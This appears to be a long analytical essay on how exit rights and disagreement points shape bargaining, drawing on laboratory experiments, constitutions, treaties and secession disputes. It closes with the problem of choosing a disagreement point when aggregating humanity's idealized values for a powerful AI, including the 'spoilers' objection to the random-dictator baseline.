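Stronger bargainers pressed their advantage much less in an older experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, one person in each pair could get roughly 80% of the total without an agreement, while the other could get little or nothing. Many pairs still split the total equally, so the stronger person got far less than they would have by refusing. The pairs bargained face to face, and those who agreed had to sign a record sheet together. Anonymity may be one reason so few of the Aberdeen students made the same sacrifice.

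### Vetoes and majority votes

A union with several members also needs a voting rule. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, had 240 students in Bilbao divide 100 tokens, worth €30, in groups of three. One randomly chosen member proposed a division and all three voted. If the proposal failed, there was a one-third chance that the talks would end and each member would receive a known disagreement payoff. Otherwise, the group tried again. A proposal needed all three votes to pass for half of the students, and two votes for the rest.

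The disagreement payoffs were 20 for each member, or 0, 20 and 40, or 0, 0 and 60. Agreement always produced a surplus of 40 tokens, so only the distribution of disagreement payoffs changed. The table compares predicted and actual average payoffs in the unequal groups, starting with the member with the lowest disagreement payoff.

| Disagreement payoffs | Voting rule | Predicted payoffs | Actual payoffs |
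|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

Under unanimity, members with higher disagreement payoffs received more, as the theory predicts. But those with a disagreement payoff of 60 averaged slightly less than 60, so they gained none of the surplus from cooperation. The theory predicted that they would gain as much as everyone else.

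The other members resisted when a proposer with a disagreement payoff of 60 asked for a larger share. The theory predicts that such a proposer will keep 82 tokens and offer the others 9 each. Proposers most often asked for 70 and offered 15 each, and even this passed only 30% of the time. An offer of 10 each passed 12% of the time. Members with no disagreement payoff who blocked a proposal alone lost substantially by doing so, on average. They were either giving up money to avoid a division they disliked or misjudging what they would get by waiting.

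Other members held out too. They offered members with a disagreement payoff of 60 an average of only 51 tokens, so those members had good reason to refuse many of these offers. When the offer was exactly 60, about a third still voted no.

Under majority rule, a high disagreement payoff could hurt a member. Most proposers in the unequal groups offered tokens to only one other member. When they chose between two members with different disagreement payoffs, they picked the one with the lower payoff 85% of the time. As a result, members with a disagreement payoff of 60 averaged 28.5 tokens, less than half of what they would have received if bargaining had broken down. In the groups with payoffs of 0, 20 and 40, members' average earnings were nearly equal, so the predicted disadvantage did not clearly appear.

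These members could not leave after losing a vote, so the experiment shows that majority rule can remove leverage from a group that has no exit, and how badly such a group can do. Sunstein would welcome the loss of leverage. Pérez-Lozano sees this kind of exclusion as part of the case for giving minorities some way to make the majority listen.

### Delay, commitment and talk

Unanimity also made agreement much harder. In theory, every first proposal should have passed. Under majority rule, between 77% and 79% did. Under unanimity, 46% passed in the groups with equal disagreement payoffs, 38% in those with payoffs of 0, 0 and 60, and 30% in those with 0, 20 and 40. Under unanimity, the unequal groups lost about two fifths of the possible surplus when talks broke down, compared with about one eighth under majority rule.

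Everyone in this experiment knew all three exit payoffs, so nobody could bluff about them. When exit payoffs are private, members have an incentive to reject a proposal in order to seem harder to satisfy, as Piazolo and Vanberg describe, and this would presumably cause further delay.

Miller and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that mistakes cost less under unanimity. In the groups with equal disagreement payoffs, a member who rejected an equal three-way split under unanimity gave up an average of about 7 tokens (€2), because the group would often agree later. Under majority rule, a member who rejected half of the total gave up about 22 tokens. If people are more careful when more is at stake, they will reject more good offers under unanimity.

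Exit payoffs may add to the delay. In earlier experiments by Miller and Vanberg, a failed vote shrank the total and nobody had a disagreement payoff. Under unanimity, between 70% and 74% of first proposals passed, even in a version where each failure reduced the total by only a tenth. Comparisons between separate experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one, but the contrast with 46% is large. It gives some support to Sunstein's worry that the possibility of exit makes ordinary decisions harder, at least when every member has a veto.

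Members of a real union can also try to commit themselves to a demand, for example by promising their voters that they will accept nothing less. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) analyzes this in a theoretical model. Before each round, every player may declare the minimum share they will accept. The declaration then either becomes binding or fails, perhaps because new information gives the player an excuse to back down.

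Under unanimity, players can all rationally make the most aggressive demand, hoping that everyone else's commitment will fail. Agreement is then possible only if at most one commitment holds. If each commitment has a 50% chance of holding, three players can agree in half of all rounds, but ten players can agree in only about 1%. When commitments rarely hold, every equilibrium of the kind Miettinen and Vanberg study involves some delay, because someone would have a reason to ask for more if demands were moderate.

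The delay disappears in their model if one player's consent becomes unnecessary. The others can then leave out a player who demands too much, so the players compete to be included by lowering their demands. The Bilbao students could not bind themselves, so their behavior does not test the whole model, but proposers did tend to exclude the member who required the most to agree. A union of ten groups might therefore avoid much of the deadlock by requiring nine votes instead of ten, although nine groups could then impose a loss on the tenth.

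In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman, which Miller and colleagues cite, letting participants communicate eliminated costly delay under unanimity and led to more equal divisions. Under majority rule, communication made divisions less equal, because potential partners competed for a place in the winning coalition and the proposer kept more.

This has some bearing on the deliberation claim. A veto does not necessarily prevent useful discussion, and people who need everyone's consent may use discussion to find terms they can all accept. But these participants were dividing money and already knew they wanted more of it. Sunstein's concern was that people who can leave will stop trying to persuade one another about what their community should do. Testing that would require having people debate the merits of a policy, with and without a right to leave, and measuring whether they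 gave reasons or changed their minds.

### Fairness, mistakes and idealized negotiators

How far these results apply to a bargain among idealized values depends on why people used so little of their leverage. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) examined several explanations. Standard models in which people maximize their own expected satisfaction could not explain the weak response, even allowing for risk aversion. A model in which people make more mistakes when they lose little by them had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people also care about what others receive could explain the main results.

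Some votes in Bilbao may still have failed because the students didn't fully work out what they could expect from waiting. Extrapolation should remove that kind of error. Idealized negotiators would presumably reach agreement more often, but they would also miss fewer chances to use a good exit payoff. If mistakes were the only thing that weakened leverage in the laboratory, idealized groups would come closer to the theoretical predictions than the students did.

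Fairness is harder to extrapolate from student subjects to idealized groups. On reflection, a group might decide that it deserves no credit for an oil field or a good harbor, and ask for less than a student would. Another might decide that it owes the others nothing beyond what they could get without it. Hoffman and Spitzer found in 1985 that people pressed an advantage harder when they had won it in a game of skill and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable, with the instructions having the larger effect. The designers of an aggregate might therefore weaken the groups' restraint by adopting a rule that counts exit payoffs, if the groups took the rule as permission to use them.

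The students were also bargaining for themselves, over amounts they could easily afford to lose. A delegate for millions of people may feel less free to give something up for fairness, particularly if those people believe their deepest values are at stake.

The equal split was easy to find in these experiments because everyone was dividing money. A devout group and a secular group have no common unit for measuring half of what they both want. Participants in the experiments used more of their bargaining power when an equal split stopped being acceptable to one side, and groups might do the same if nobody could say what an equal split was. Equal claims on resources, or equal weight for every person, could replace the equal split. But a group with a high exit payoff might reject either one, much as the Aberdeen students rarely accepted half when they could get more without an agreement.

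## The record of constitutions, treaties and secession disputes

The history of real unions covers two centuries of constitutions, thousands of treaties, and disputes in which one can check what a region or country gained by threatening to leave. It can't show the effect of exit rights as cleanly as an experiment, because those rights were not assigned at random.

### What constitutions provide

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019), in *From Catalonia to California*, sorted the world's constitutions from 1789 to 2015 into four groups:

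- Some allow secession. This group includes constitutions that attach conditions or give the right to only one region.
- Some are silent on the subject.
- Some prohibit it implicitly, for example by calling the nation indivisible or by requiring the national legislature to approve any change of territory.
- Some prohibit it explicitly. Myanmar's 2008 constitution, for instance, forbids any part of the country ever to secede.

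Of the 190 countries in the data for 2014, 127 had constitutions that were silent on secession. Another 25 prohibited it explicitly and 32 implicitly. Only five allowed it: Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Sudan and Uzbekistan. A more recent count by Leventoglu and colleagues lists four: Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The lists differ partly because people disagree about what counts as allowing secession. Croatia's entry probably reflects its preamble, which asserts the Croatian nation's own right to secede but does not let any region leave Croatia.

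Most of the other unions that have granted the right to secede no longer exist in the same form. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, Montenegro left its union with Serbia in 2006, and South Sudan left Sudan in 2011. France's 1958 constitution let overseas territories leave the French Community, and its African members became independent within a few years. On the Caribbean island of Nevis, about 62% of voters chose independence from Saint Kitts in 1998, but the constitution required two thirds, so the islands stayed together.

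Secession clauses may have had little to do with this record, even though it looks bad for exit rights. The Soviet constitution contained a right to secede for decades, but the Communist Party made it impossible to use. Ginsburg and Versteeg do not think the right directly caused the Soviet or Yugoslav breakup. They suggest it may have helped the Soviet Union dissolve peacefully by providing a legal way out. Yugoslavia also had a secession clause, but its breakup was long and extremely violent.

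### Breakups, popular support and violence

To look for wider patterns, Ginsburg and Versteeg added their coding of constitutions to three existing datasets. The first, by the political scientist Philip Roeder, covers regions and overseas territories that had their own jurisdictions between 1900 and 2001. In the table, each region counts once for every year it appears in the data.

| Constitution's approach to secession | Region-years | Secessions | Secessions per 100 region-years |
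|---|---|---|---|
| Allows it | 1,640 | 38 | 2.3 |
| Silent | 3,942 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Implicit prohibition | 1,911 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Explicit prohibition | 114 | 0 | 0 |

After allowing for factors such as political turmoil, prior statehood, and differences of language and religion, they estimate that secession was about eleven times less likely under a constitution that didn't mention secession than under one with a right to secede, and about eight times less likely under one that implicitly prohibited it. A right to secede is therefore associated with more secession, but the estimates don't show that prohibiting secession prevents it any better than not mentioning it.

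The absence of secessions under explicit prohibitions is weak evidence that prohibitions prevent secession. If those regions had seceded at the same rate as regions under constitutions that don't mention secession, the expected number in 114 region-years would be less than one, and the chance of seeing none would be almost even. The 38 secessions in the first row are also not independent, because the Soviet Union and the French Community each lost a dozen or more members. Roeder's data include colonies, which had different reasons for leaving, but Ginsburg and Versteeg still found less secession under more restrictive constitutions when they excluded overseas territories.

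The second dataset, by Jason Sorens, rates popular support for secessionist organizations among 283 regionally concentrated ethnic groups in 2003. In this dataset, prohibitions on secession do seem to reduce support. An otherwise average group had an estimated 70% chance of having no secessionist activity under a prohibition and a 48% chance without one. The estimated chance that most of the group supported secessionist organizations was 2% with a prohibition and 8% without. A right to secede had no statistically significant effect on support, but very few countries had such a right, so the data could easily have missed an effect.

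The third dataset, by Bridget Coggins, covers 256 secessionist conflicts. Conflicts in countries with a right to secede were less violent. Constitutional silence lowered the estimated chance that a conflict would pass a year without significant fighting from 78% to 56%, and an implicit prohibition lowered it from 69% to 47%. Explicit prohibitions had no significant effect on violence. Ginsburg and Versteeg conclude that ambiguity may be the worst choice, because a movement can grow believing that secession might be legal before a government or court tells it that secession is illegal. They disagree with the constitutional lawyer Vicki Jackson, who suggests that silence is the best option.

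Ginsburg and Versteeg illustrate the danger with Catalonia. Spain's 1978 constitution refers to the nation's "indissoluble unity" but does not mention secession. In 2006 Catalonia adopted a new statute of autonomy, which had 223 articles instead of 58 and called Catalonia a nation in its preamble. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that this word had no legal effect and struck down several other provisions. Mass protests followed, and support for independence grew. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that a clear ban from the start might have kept the movement from forming. But the protesters were also angry about losing powers that Catalans had approved in a referendum, and a clearer ban on secession would not have removed that grievance.

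Ginsburg and Versteeg stress that these correlations do not establish what the clauses caused. Their data on breakups and battle deaths would also miss Sunstein's main concern, which was a region that stays and collects concessions.

### Why treaties so often have exit clauses

Treaties follow almost the opposite pattern from constitutions. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) cites a random sample of 142 international agreements, 60% of which had an exit clause. Most of these agreements were between only two countries, so the figure is weak evidence about large unions. Human rights treaties in the sample almost always had an exit clause, while more than half of the security agreements did not.

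Countries use withdrawal clauses more often than many lawyers assume, but most treaties never lose a member. Between 1945 and 2004, countries withdrew from multilateral agreements 1,546 times. Those withdrawals were from only 191 of the 5,416 agreements, or 3.5%.

The contrast with constitutions exists partly because most treaties cover much less, which is also why Sunstein exempted loose confederations from his argument. Countries negotiating a treaty are also independent already and can refuse to sign. Helfer describes an exit clause as insurance against an agreement that turns out badly, which makes countries more willing to join and to accept demanding commitments. But a member may also threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others may invest less in an arrangement that could end.

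Negotiators try to reduce this problem by making withdrawal slow. A typical clause requires six or twelve months' notice, and the departing country has to keep its obligations in the meantime. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years after withdrawal. But most clauses don't require a reason for leaving, so they delay a selfish withdrawal as much as a justified one.

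A few treaties come close to a waiver of exit. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee held that no country could withdraw from it. The covenant has no exit clause, and the committee reasoned that the rights in it belong to a country's people, so a government can't take them away by withdrawing. North Korea sent the committee an overdue report three years later and took part in its review, apparently accepting that it was still a member.

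Treaty withdrawals also provide direct evidence of leverage. According to Helfer, the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press the other members to change how they ran these bodies, and later rejoined. Both organizations lost money and support when it left. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old agreement on world trade and joined the new World Trade Organization, which required members to accept nearly all of its rules as a package. Developing countries had special benefits under the old agreement, but these were of little use without the two largest markets, so they accepted the package, including obligations that favored American and European interests.

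Small members would rarely have such influence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one member's departure may not affect an organization's survival, while the departure of a dominant regional power can lead to reform. This fits Sunstein's expectation that a right to leave mostly helps members whose departure would hurt the others.

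### Which unions adopt exit rights

Comparisons between unions with and without exit rights have a selection problem, because founders are most likely to discuss secession when some region is already thinking about leaving. Ginsburg and Versteeg liken this to the finding that cities with more police have more crime, which doesn't mean that the police cause it.

Suppose ten fragile unions adopt a secession clause and four of them break up, while ninety secure unions omit it and nine break up. If five of the fragile unions would have broken up without the clause, it prevented one breakup, even though unions with the clause broke up four times as often as those without it (40% versus 10%).

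Another difficulty is that datasets of countries leave out unions that never formed. If six of the ten fragile unions could have formed only with an exit right, omitting that right would have left four in the data, even though the members of the other six might have been better off together. Leventoglu and colleagues' model predicts that such cases exist, but historians can seldom identify a union that would have formed if someone had offered the right terms.

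The rarity of exit rights is also only weak evidence that they work badly. Ginsburg and Versteeg attribute it to constitutional bargaining. A central government cares a great deal about prohibiting secession, while a region with no plans to leave may accept a prohibition in return for control over its schools or taxes. A region strong enough to leave at once doesn't need the right. The regions most interested in it are too weak to leave now but expect to grow stronger, and the central government will demand large concessions from them in return. Exit rights could therefore be rare even if they are useful, because the founders who would have to grant them have the most to lose.

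Ginsburg and Versteeg partly address selection by comparing only countries that have regions or groups capable of seceding. But these countries may still differ in how much their regions distrust the central government, which affects both the choice of clause and the risk of a breakup. Studying individual disputes can't solve this problem either, though it does show what the parties demanded and received.

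### Canada

In 1995, Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. Pérez-Lozano recounts that some commentators thought a "Yes" vote would have made secession inevitable, while others thought secession would still have been impossible. These views imply very different amounts of leverage, and nobody could know which was right without a "Yes" vote.

The federal government made some concessions soon afterward. Parliament passed a resolution recognizing Quebec as a distinct society, and a 1996 law gave the province an effective veto over most constitutional amendments. These concessions concerned Quebec's place in the constitution, which was the subject of the dispute, so they don't resemble the unrelated favors that Sunstein worried about. They were also limited, because the resolution did not change the constitution and the law gave vetoes to other parts of the country too.

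Before Quebec's 1980 referendum, Pierre Trudeau promised a renewed Canada. Quebec voted to stay, and in 1982 his government adopted a new constitutional settlement without the province's consent. Many Quebec nationalists saw this as a broken promise. A region loses much of its leverage once it votes to remain, so it has reason to want concessions in writing before the vote.

The Supreme Court's 1998 opinion established a duty to negotiate after a clear vote to leave, and in Pérez-Lozano's account the federal and Quebec governments both claimed victory. The Clarity Act of 2000 then let the federal House of Commons decide whether a question and a majority were clear, without fixing a percentage. The federal government may not negotiate secession if the House finds that either was unclear. The act therefore made it less certain what vote would secure the negotiations that the opinion had guaranteed.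 Quebec's legislature replied with a law declaring that 50% plus one vote is enough.

Quebec again has a government that favors independence. In October 2026 the Parti Québécois won 59 of the 127 seats in the provincial legislature with 28% of the vote, so it needs the support of other parties to govern (Rovinsky, *The Parti Québécois Won. What Did Quebec Decide?*, 2026). Its leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, has promised another referendum, but only after Donald Trump leaves office (AP, *Quebec Separatist Party That Promises Another Independence Referendum Wins Election*, 2026). Few Quebecers want to separate (Fleguel, *Independence is unpopular in Quebec, polls show*, 2026).

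These circumstances make an immediate exit threat hard to believe. The delay suggests that what Quebec would gain by leaving depends partly on events outside Canada, since independence looks riskier while an American president is threatening to annex the country. The election could still strengthen Quebec's bargaining position later if the federal government expects support for independence to grow and makes concessions to prevent it.

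Alberta is closer to the case that worries Sunstein, a rich region with resources that the others want. On October 19, 2026, Albertans voted on whether to begin a process that could lead to a binding vote on separation. ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) gives the unofficial result as 76% for remaining in Canada and 24% for starting the process. Premier Danielle Smith opposed independence but had called the vote under pressure from separatists in her party.

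Keith Wilson, a separatist leader, said the result showed that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province "needs to be treated better". He was using votes for exit as evidence for a demand that Canada could meet without Alberta leaving. But a referendum can also expose a bluff. Before the vote, other Canadians could only guess how many Albertans were serious about leaving, and a 24% vote for exit gives them less reason to worry than a close result would have.

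It's hard to tell whether Alberta's separatist movement won anything. In November 2025 the federal government agreed to support a new oil pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific and to relax some climate rules, which Alberta had long wanted. The movement may have helped, but the trade war with the United States also gave Ottawa a strong reason to find other buyers for Canadian oil.

### The United Kingdom and Article 50

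Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, allows any member state to leave. Decades earlier, Britain had used the prospect of exit as leverage without such a clause. In 1975 Harold Wilson's government renegotiated the terms of British membership, winning a mechanism to correct unfair budget contributions and better access for New Zealand's dairy products. It then recommended staying, and two thirds of voters agreed.

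David Cameron tried something similar. He had promised a referendum, and in February 2016 the other governments agreed to new terms for Britain:

- It could limit in-work benefits for newly arrived workers from other member states for up to four years.
- The commitment to an "ever closer union" would no longer apply to it.
- Countries outside the euro would get safeguards against discrimination by those inside.

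Britain clearly won these concessions by threatening to leave, since they were to take effect only if it voted to remain. They dealt with Britain's main complaints, which were about migration, sovereignty and finance. But the other governments refused to let Britain cap the number of migrants from the rest of the union, because they regarded free movement as fundamental. Cameron could use the referendum to get better terms, but he had no control over whether voters would accept them. In June, 52% voted to leave, and the offer lapsed.

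The balance changed when Britain gave notice under Article 50 in March 2017. The article sets a two-year deadline, after which membership ends with or without a withdrawal agreement unless every other member agrees to an extension. Leaving without a deal became the disagreement point. That outcome would have hurt both sides, but Britain more, because it depended much more on trade with the rest of the union than the rest did on trade with Britain. The other members were able to insist on progress on money, citizens' rights and the Irish border before they would discuss future trade.

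In *Wightman*, the European Court of Justice had to decide whether Britain could cancel its notice of withdrawal from the European Union. The Council and the Commission argued that cancelling should require the unanimous consent of the other governments. Otherwise, they warned, a country could give notice, negotiate, cancel if it disliked the offer, and start again with a new two-year period. In December 2018 the court ruled that a member could cancel its notice without the others' consent at any time before it left. The cancellation had to be unconditional and would leave the terms of membership unchanged.

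The ruling could make threats less risky, as the Council and the Commission feared, because a country can give notice as a bluff and later withdraw it. But it also makes the bluff less convincing. If notice were irrevocable, giving it would commit a country to leaving, and the others would have to take that seriously. After *Wightman*, they know that the country will leave only if it still wants to when the deadline arrives. The outside option principle then applies, although the others might still give way to avoid two years of uncertainty.

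### Ethiopia and Burma

In Canada and the European Union, everyone expected the central authorities to respect the rules on leaving. When authorities don't respect those rules, as in Ethiopia and Burma, a formal right to leave may be worth little.

Ethiopia's civil war ended in 1991 with the Tigray People's Liberation Front in control of the government. According to Ginsburg and Versteeg, the Front believed that the Oromo, the country's largest ethnic group, would not join a transitional government without a right to secede. The right, now in Article 39 of the constitution, therefore secured the initial participation of groups that had reason to distrust the new rulers.

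There is much less evidence that the right to leave won concessions later. An authoritarian government kept the country together by force, and a region that tried to leave could expect the army to respond. In 2020 a dispute between the federal government and Tigray's leaders over elections and authority turned into a two-year war, although Tigray had a constitutional right to leave. A milder form of exit has worked better. The constitution also lets an ethnic group form its own state within the federation, and the Sidama people did so in 2020 after a referendum.

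Burma's 1947 constitution, adopted shortly before independence from Britain, offered a similar bargain. It allowed states other than Kachin and Karen to secede after ten years. The promise helped persuade Shan leaders to join the union, and the waiting period gave the government time to show that membership was worthwhile.

After the ten years had passed, Shan and other minority leaders asked for a looser federation. Prime Minister U Nu agreed to discuss their demands in early 1962. The army, which regarded federalism as a step toward secession, seized power that March and arrested him and many of the minority leaders. The right to leave may have helped persuade U Nu to hear them, but it also gave the generals an excuse to end the talks. Restoring the right became a major demand of minority groups in the decades of civil war that followed.

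The models of federations in which an exit right protects a weaker member assume that the member can use the right and knows what it would lose by doing so. In Burma and Ethiopia, using the right carried a risk of war. A right that is unsafe to use adds little to a region's exit payoff, though founders may still accept it as a sign of good faith.

### Russian regions and federal money

Post-Soviet Russia allows a more systematic test of the leverage claim, because dozens of its regions dealt with the same central government at the same time. Many declared themselves sovereign in 1990 and 1991, and some withheld taxes. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined which regions received the most money from Moscow in the 1992 budget year, after subtracting the taxes they paid. He found that the money did not simply go to the neediest regions. Other things being equal,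 regions received more if they had declared sovereignty early, had seen large strikes, or had voted against President Boris Yeltsin.

Treisman described this as a policy of appeasement, and argued in later work that it helped hold the country together. The regions that caused the most trouble got the most money, and most of them then became less troublesome. They could spend the money on anything, so these concessions come closer to what Sunstein feared than Quebec's constitutional vetoes do. Quieter regions bore part of the cost, because money given to defiant regions was not available to them.

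The results are still correlations. A region in economic trouble might both protest and qualify for aid, and Treisman accounted for many differences between regions but could not measure them all. Strikes and hostile votes also put pressure on Moscow without any threat to leave, so his evidence links more aid to several kinds of defiance, including exit threats.

Moscow was willing to make financial concessions to regions that wanted better terms for staying in the new Russian federation, but it went to war with the one that tried to leave. Oil-rich Tatarstan refused to sign the 1992 treaty that defined the federation, and in 1994 it negotiated a separate agreement that let it keep more of its revenue. Chechnya declared full independence and acted on it, and Russia invaded in December 1994.

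None of these regions needed a constitutional right to secede, and Russia's 1993 constitution does not contain one. Similarly, in 1832 South Carolina declared that federal tariffs would not apply there and threatened to secede if the federal government used force. Congress authorized force but also voted to reduce the tariffs gradually, and the state backed down. Omitting an exit right, as Sunstein recommends, does not prevent exit threats. It may still make them rarer or riskier, but the Russian data can't show this because no Russian region had the right.

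### Evidence about deliberation

There is much less evidence that the prospect of exit makes people reason together less well than that it gives them leverage. Researchers can count votes, transfers and deaths, but it's harder to measure whether members of a union listen to each other. The closest large comparison, Sorens's data on popular support for secessionist organizations, shows no clear effect from a right to secede, so it doesn't support Sunstein's prediction that such a right would increase factional struggle. But support for secession is a poor measure of deliberation, since people may come to favor independence after careful argument.

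Some evidence suggests that members try persuasion before exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, find that withdrawal is often a last attempt to negotiate changes after efforts within the organization have failed. According to *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organizations, the reforms that follow withdrawals or threats of withdrawal often strengthen the organization. The threat may have forced members to discuss a problem they had been ignoring, but it is equally possible that one powerful member got its way, because an organization can become stronger without anyone having been persuaded.

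The effect of possible secession on political debate varied between disputes. About 94% of registered voters took part in Quebec's 1995 referendum, so the possibility of leaving certainly drew public attention. In Alberta, the separatist Jeff Rath told ABC News that his movement had "dominated the conversation in the last year", which he regarded as an achievement. Sunstein might consider this harmful, since a year spent arguing about independence leaves less time for other issues, such as hospitals. In Burma, minority leaders and the government were already discussing reform when the army, fearing secession, ended the discussions.

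A proper test would compare how members of a union argue about ordinary policy when they can leave and when they cannot. Political scientists rate parliamentary debates by, for example, checking whether speakers give reasons for their demands and respond to counterarguments. Nobody appears to have used these ratings to compare federations with and without exit rights. The European Union's adoption of Article 50 in 2009 may allow a before-and-after comparison with mostly the same members, but their governments do much of their bargaining in private.

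## Thought experiments: who gains from each disagreement point

When Britain gave notice that it would leave the European Union, both sides could make a reasonable guess at what would happen without a deal. When a group refuses to have its idealized values combined with everyone else's, nobody can guess what follows until someone decides what refusal leads to. That decision helps some groups and hurts others before any bargaining starts. There are at least five candidates:

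- A lottery picks one person, whose idealized values then decide everything.
- Nobody builds the AI, and the world carries on without it.
- Each group gets its own share of the world's resources and does what it likes with them.
- The majority goes ahead, and the dissenters live with whatever it chooses.
- Groups withdraw their support before the launch, and the powerful ones obstruct the project or build a rival AI.

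### How the disagreement point changes the choice

Suppose an AI has to choose between two plans for two groups. The first group cares about suffering anywhere in the world, and the second cares only about its own district. Compared with the world as it is, plan A is worth 2 to the first group and 10 to the second, while plan B is worth 4 and 6. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains, is plan B.

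Now suppose the disagreement point is the worst outcome the AI could bring about. That outcome is 10,000 units worse than the present world for the first group, which cares about everyone the AI might hurt, but only 2 units worse for the second. Both plans now look like much bigger gains, and the choice switches to the other plan.

| Disagreement point | Product of gains, plan A | Product of gains, plan B | Nash choice |
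|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | B |
| The worst outcome | 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 | 10,004 × 8 = 80,032 | A |

The plans and each group's opinion of them are unchanged. But the first group now has so much to lose from disagreement that the difference between 2 and 4 hardly affects its gain, while moving from A to B still reduces the second group's gain by a third. The first group loses influence because it cares about more people. Even a less extreme shift, lowering the disagreement point by 3 for the first group and 2 for the second, is enough to change the choice, since the products are then 60 for A and 56 for B.

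The same difficulty arises when the bargainers are moral theories in one person's head. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no fact about what would happen if such theories failed to agree, so one can only look for a disagreement point that gives sensible results. They consider the worst available outcome for each theory, the random-dictator baseline, and a fixed point such as doing nothing, but find none uniquely compelling.

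They do give a reason for ignoring options that are worse than some alternative according to every theory. In their example, a foundation is unsure whether animals matter morally, and it receives an application to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. Neither theory recommends funding this. Suppose the foundation has equal confidence in both theories and sets each theory's disagreement payoff to the value of its worst application. With their numbers, the rat experiments lower the disagreement payoff of the theory that counts animals from 10 to −50. The Nash choice then moves from a project worth 15 on that theory to one worth 10. An AI could think of far worse options than any foundation receives, so a baseline that counted all of them would be even less stable.

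A bad disagreement point can also let a very unlikely theory win. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and according to each theory, its own favorite option is 1 unit better than the other's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight the Nash product by confidence, which normally favors the likelier theory heavily. But their formula still selects the 1% theory's favorite outright if disagreement is more than 99 units worse than conceding according to the likelier theory, and no worse than conceding according to the unlikely one.

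### The random dictator and the spoilers

The random-dictator baseline began as a way to protect minorities. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) had the delegates act as though a lottery would settle each vote, because otherwise a bloc with just over half of the votes would have absolute power. Newberry and Ord similarly defend their voting lottery as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. The baseline seems fair for people with ordinary disagreements, because everyone has the same small chance of deciding everything and almost everyone would prefer a compromise to that chance.

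In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg uses a thought experiment to show what happens when some people want to hurt others. Every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. A tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment a powerful AI can devise.

The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment if it were nearly certain, because their few votes give the maximum punishment only a small chance. The heretics would rather have the lesser punishment for certain than run even a small risk of the maximum one. By their own values, both sides therefore do best to vote for the lesser punishment, which wins by a huge margin with the votes of its victims. The lesser punishment can itself be appalling, and the only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something much worse.

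In Bostrom's version of the parliament, the lottery never takes place, so the fanatics could never have imposed the maximum punishment on their own. The heretics give way to avoid a risk that exists only in the delegates' instructions. Newberry and Ord's version does draw lots, so the risk would be real.

In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection and put figures on it. He calls the people who want terrible outcomes for others "spoilants"; the more familiar word is spoilers. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and count the best future for everyone else as +1 and an empty one as 0. If the spoilers would create a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the others can expect the following from the lottery:

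0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would rather give the spoilers the entire future, provided they create no hell, than accept the lottery.

The table shows how the result depends on what the 1% would do if chosen. It assumes that the others value the future in proportion to the resources they control.

| What the 1% would create for the others | What the others expect from the lottery | Most they would concede |
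|---|---|---|
| Nothing, good or bad (0) | 0.99 | 1% of the future |
| Harm as bad as heaven is good (−1) | 0.98 | 2% |
| Harm 10 times as bad (−10) | 0.89 | 11% |
| Harm 50 times as bad (−50) | 0.49 | 51% |
| Harm 100 times as bad (−100) | −0.01 | All of it |

A group that only wants everything for itself can demand at most a share proportional to its population. A group that also wants to harm others can demand more, and the limit rises with the harm it wants to do. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would expect −9.01 from the lottery, so they would accept even an outcome nine times as bad as heaven is good. This is why Cederborg's heretics vote for their own punishment. A bargaining rule that split the gains from agreement would leave the others somewhat better off than these limits, but the gains would still be measured from a terrible starting point.

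Spoilers don't need to bluff. A spoiler who won the lottery really would create hell and be pleased with the result, and an AI that could read the delegates' values perfectly would confirm this. By contrast, when a region that would be worse off outside a union threatens to leave, the other regions can refuse to believe it, because leaving would hurt the region itself. Bostrom's rule that delegates should not engage in blackmail doesn't obviously help, since the spoilers' delegates need only vote for what the spoilers want.

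The problem can arise without extreme suffering. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggests imagining five people, one of them a sadist, who have to decide about cake and spanking. The sadist could get extra cake, or have the others spanked more mildly, in return for not voting for the worst spanking.

Bostrom had good reason not to worry about this when writing about moral uncertainty. Cederborg (2025) observes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that few people have any confidence in a moral theory that requires harming another theory they also find plausible. But a group of several billion people is certain to include some who want to hurt others. A procedure that was reasonably safe for one conscientious person therefore became dangerous when Arbital applied it to humanity.

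Yudkowsky adds that anyone who can't reliably spot this flaw in the random-dictator baseline isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that this may include him.

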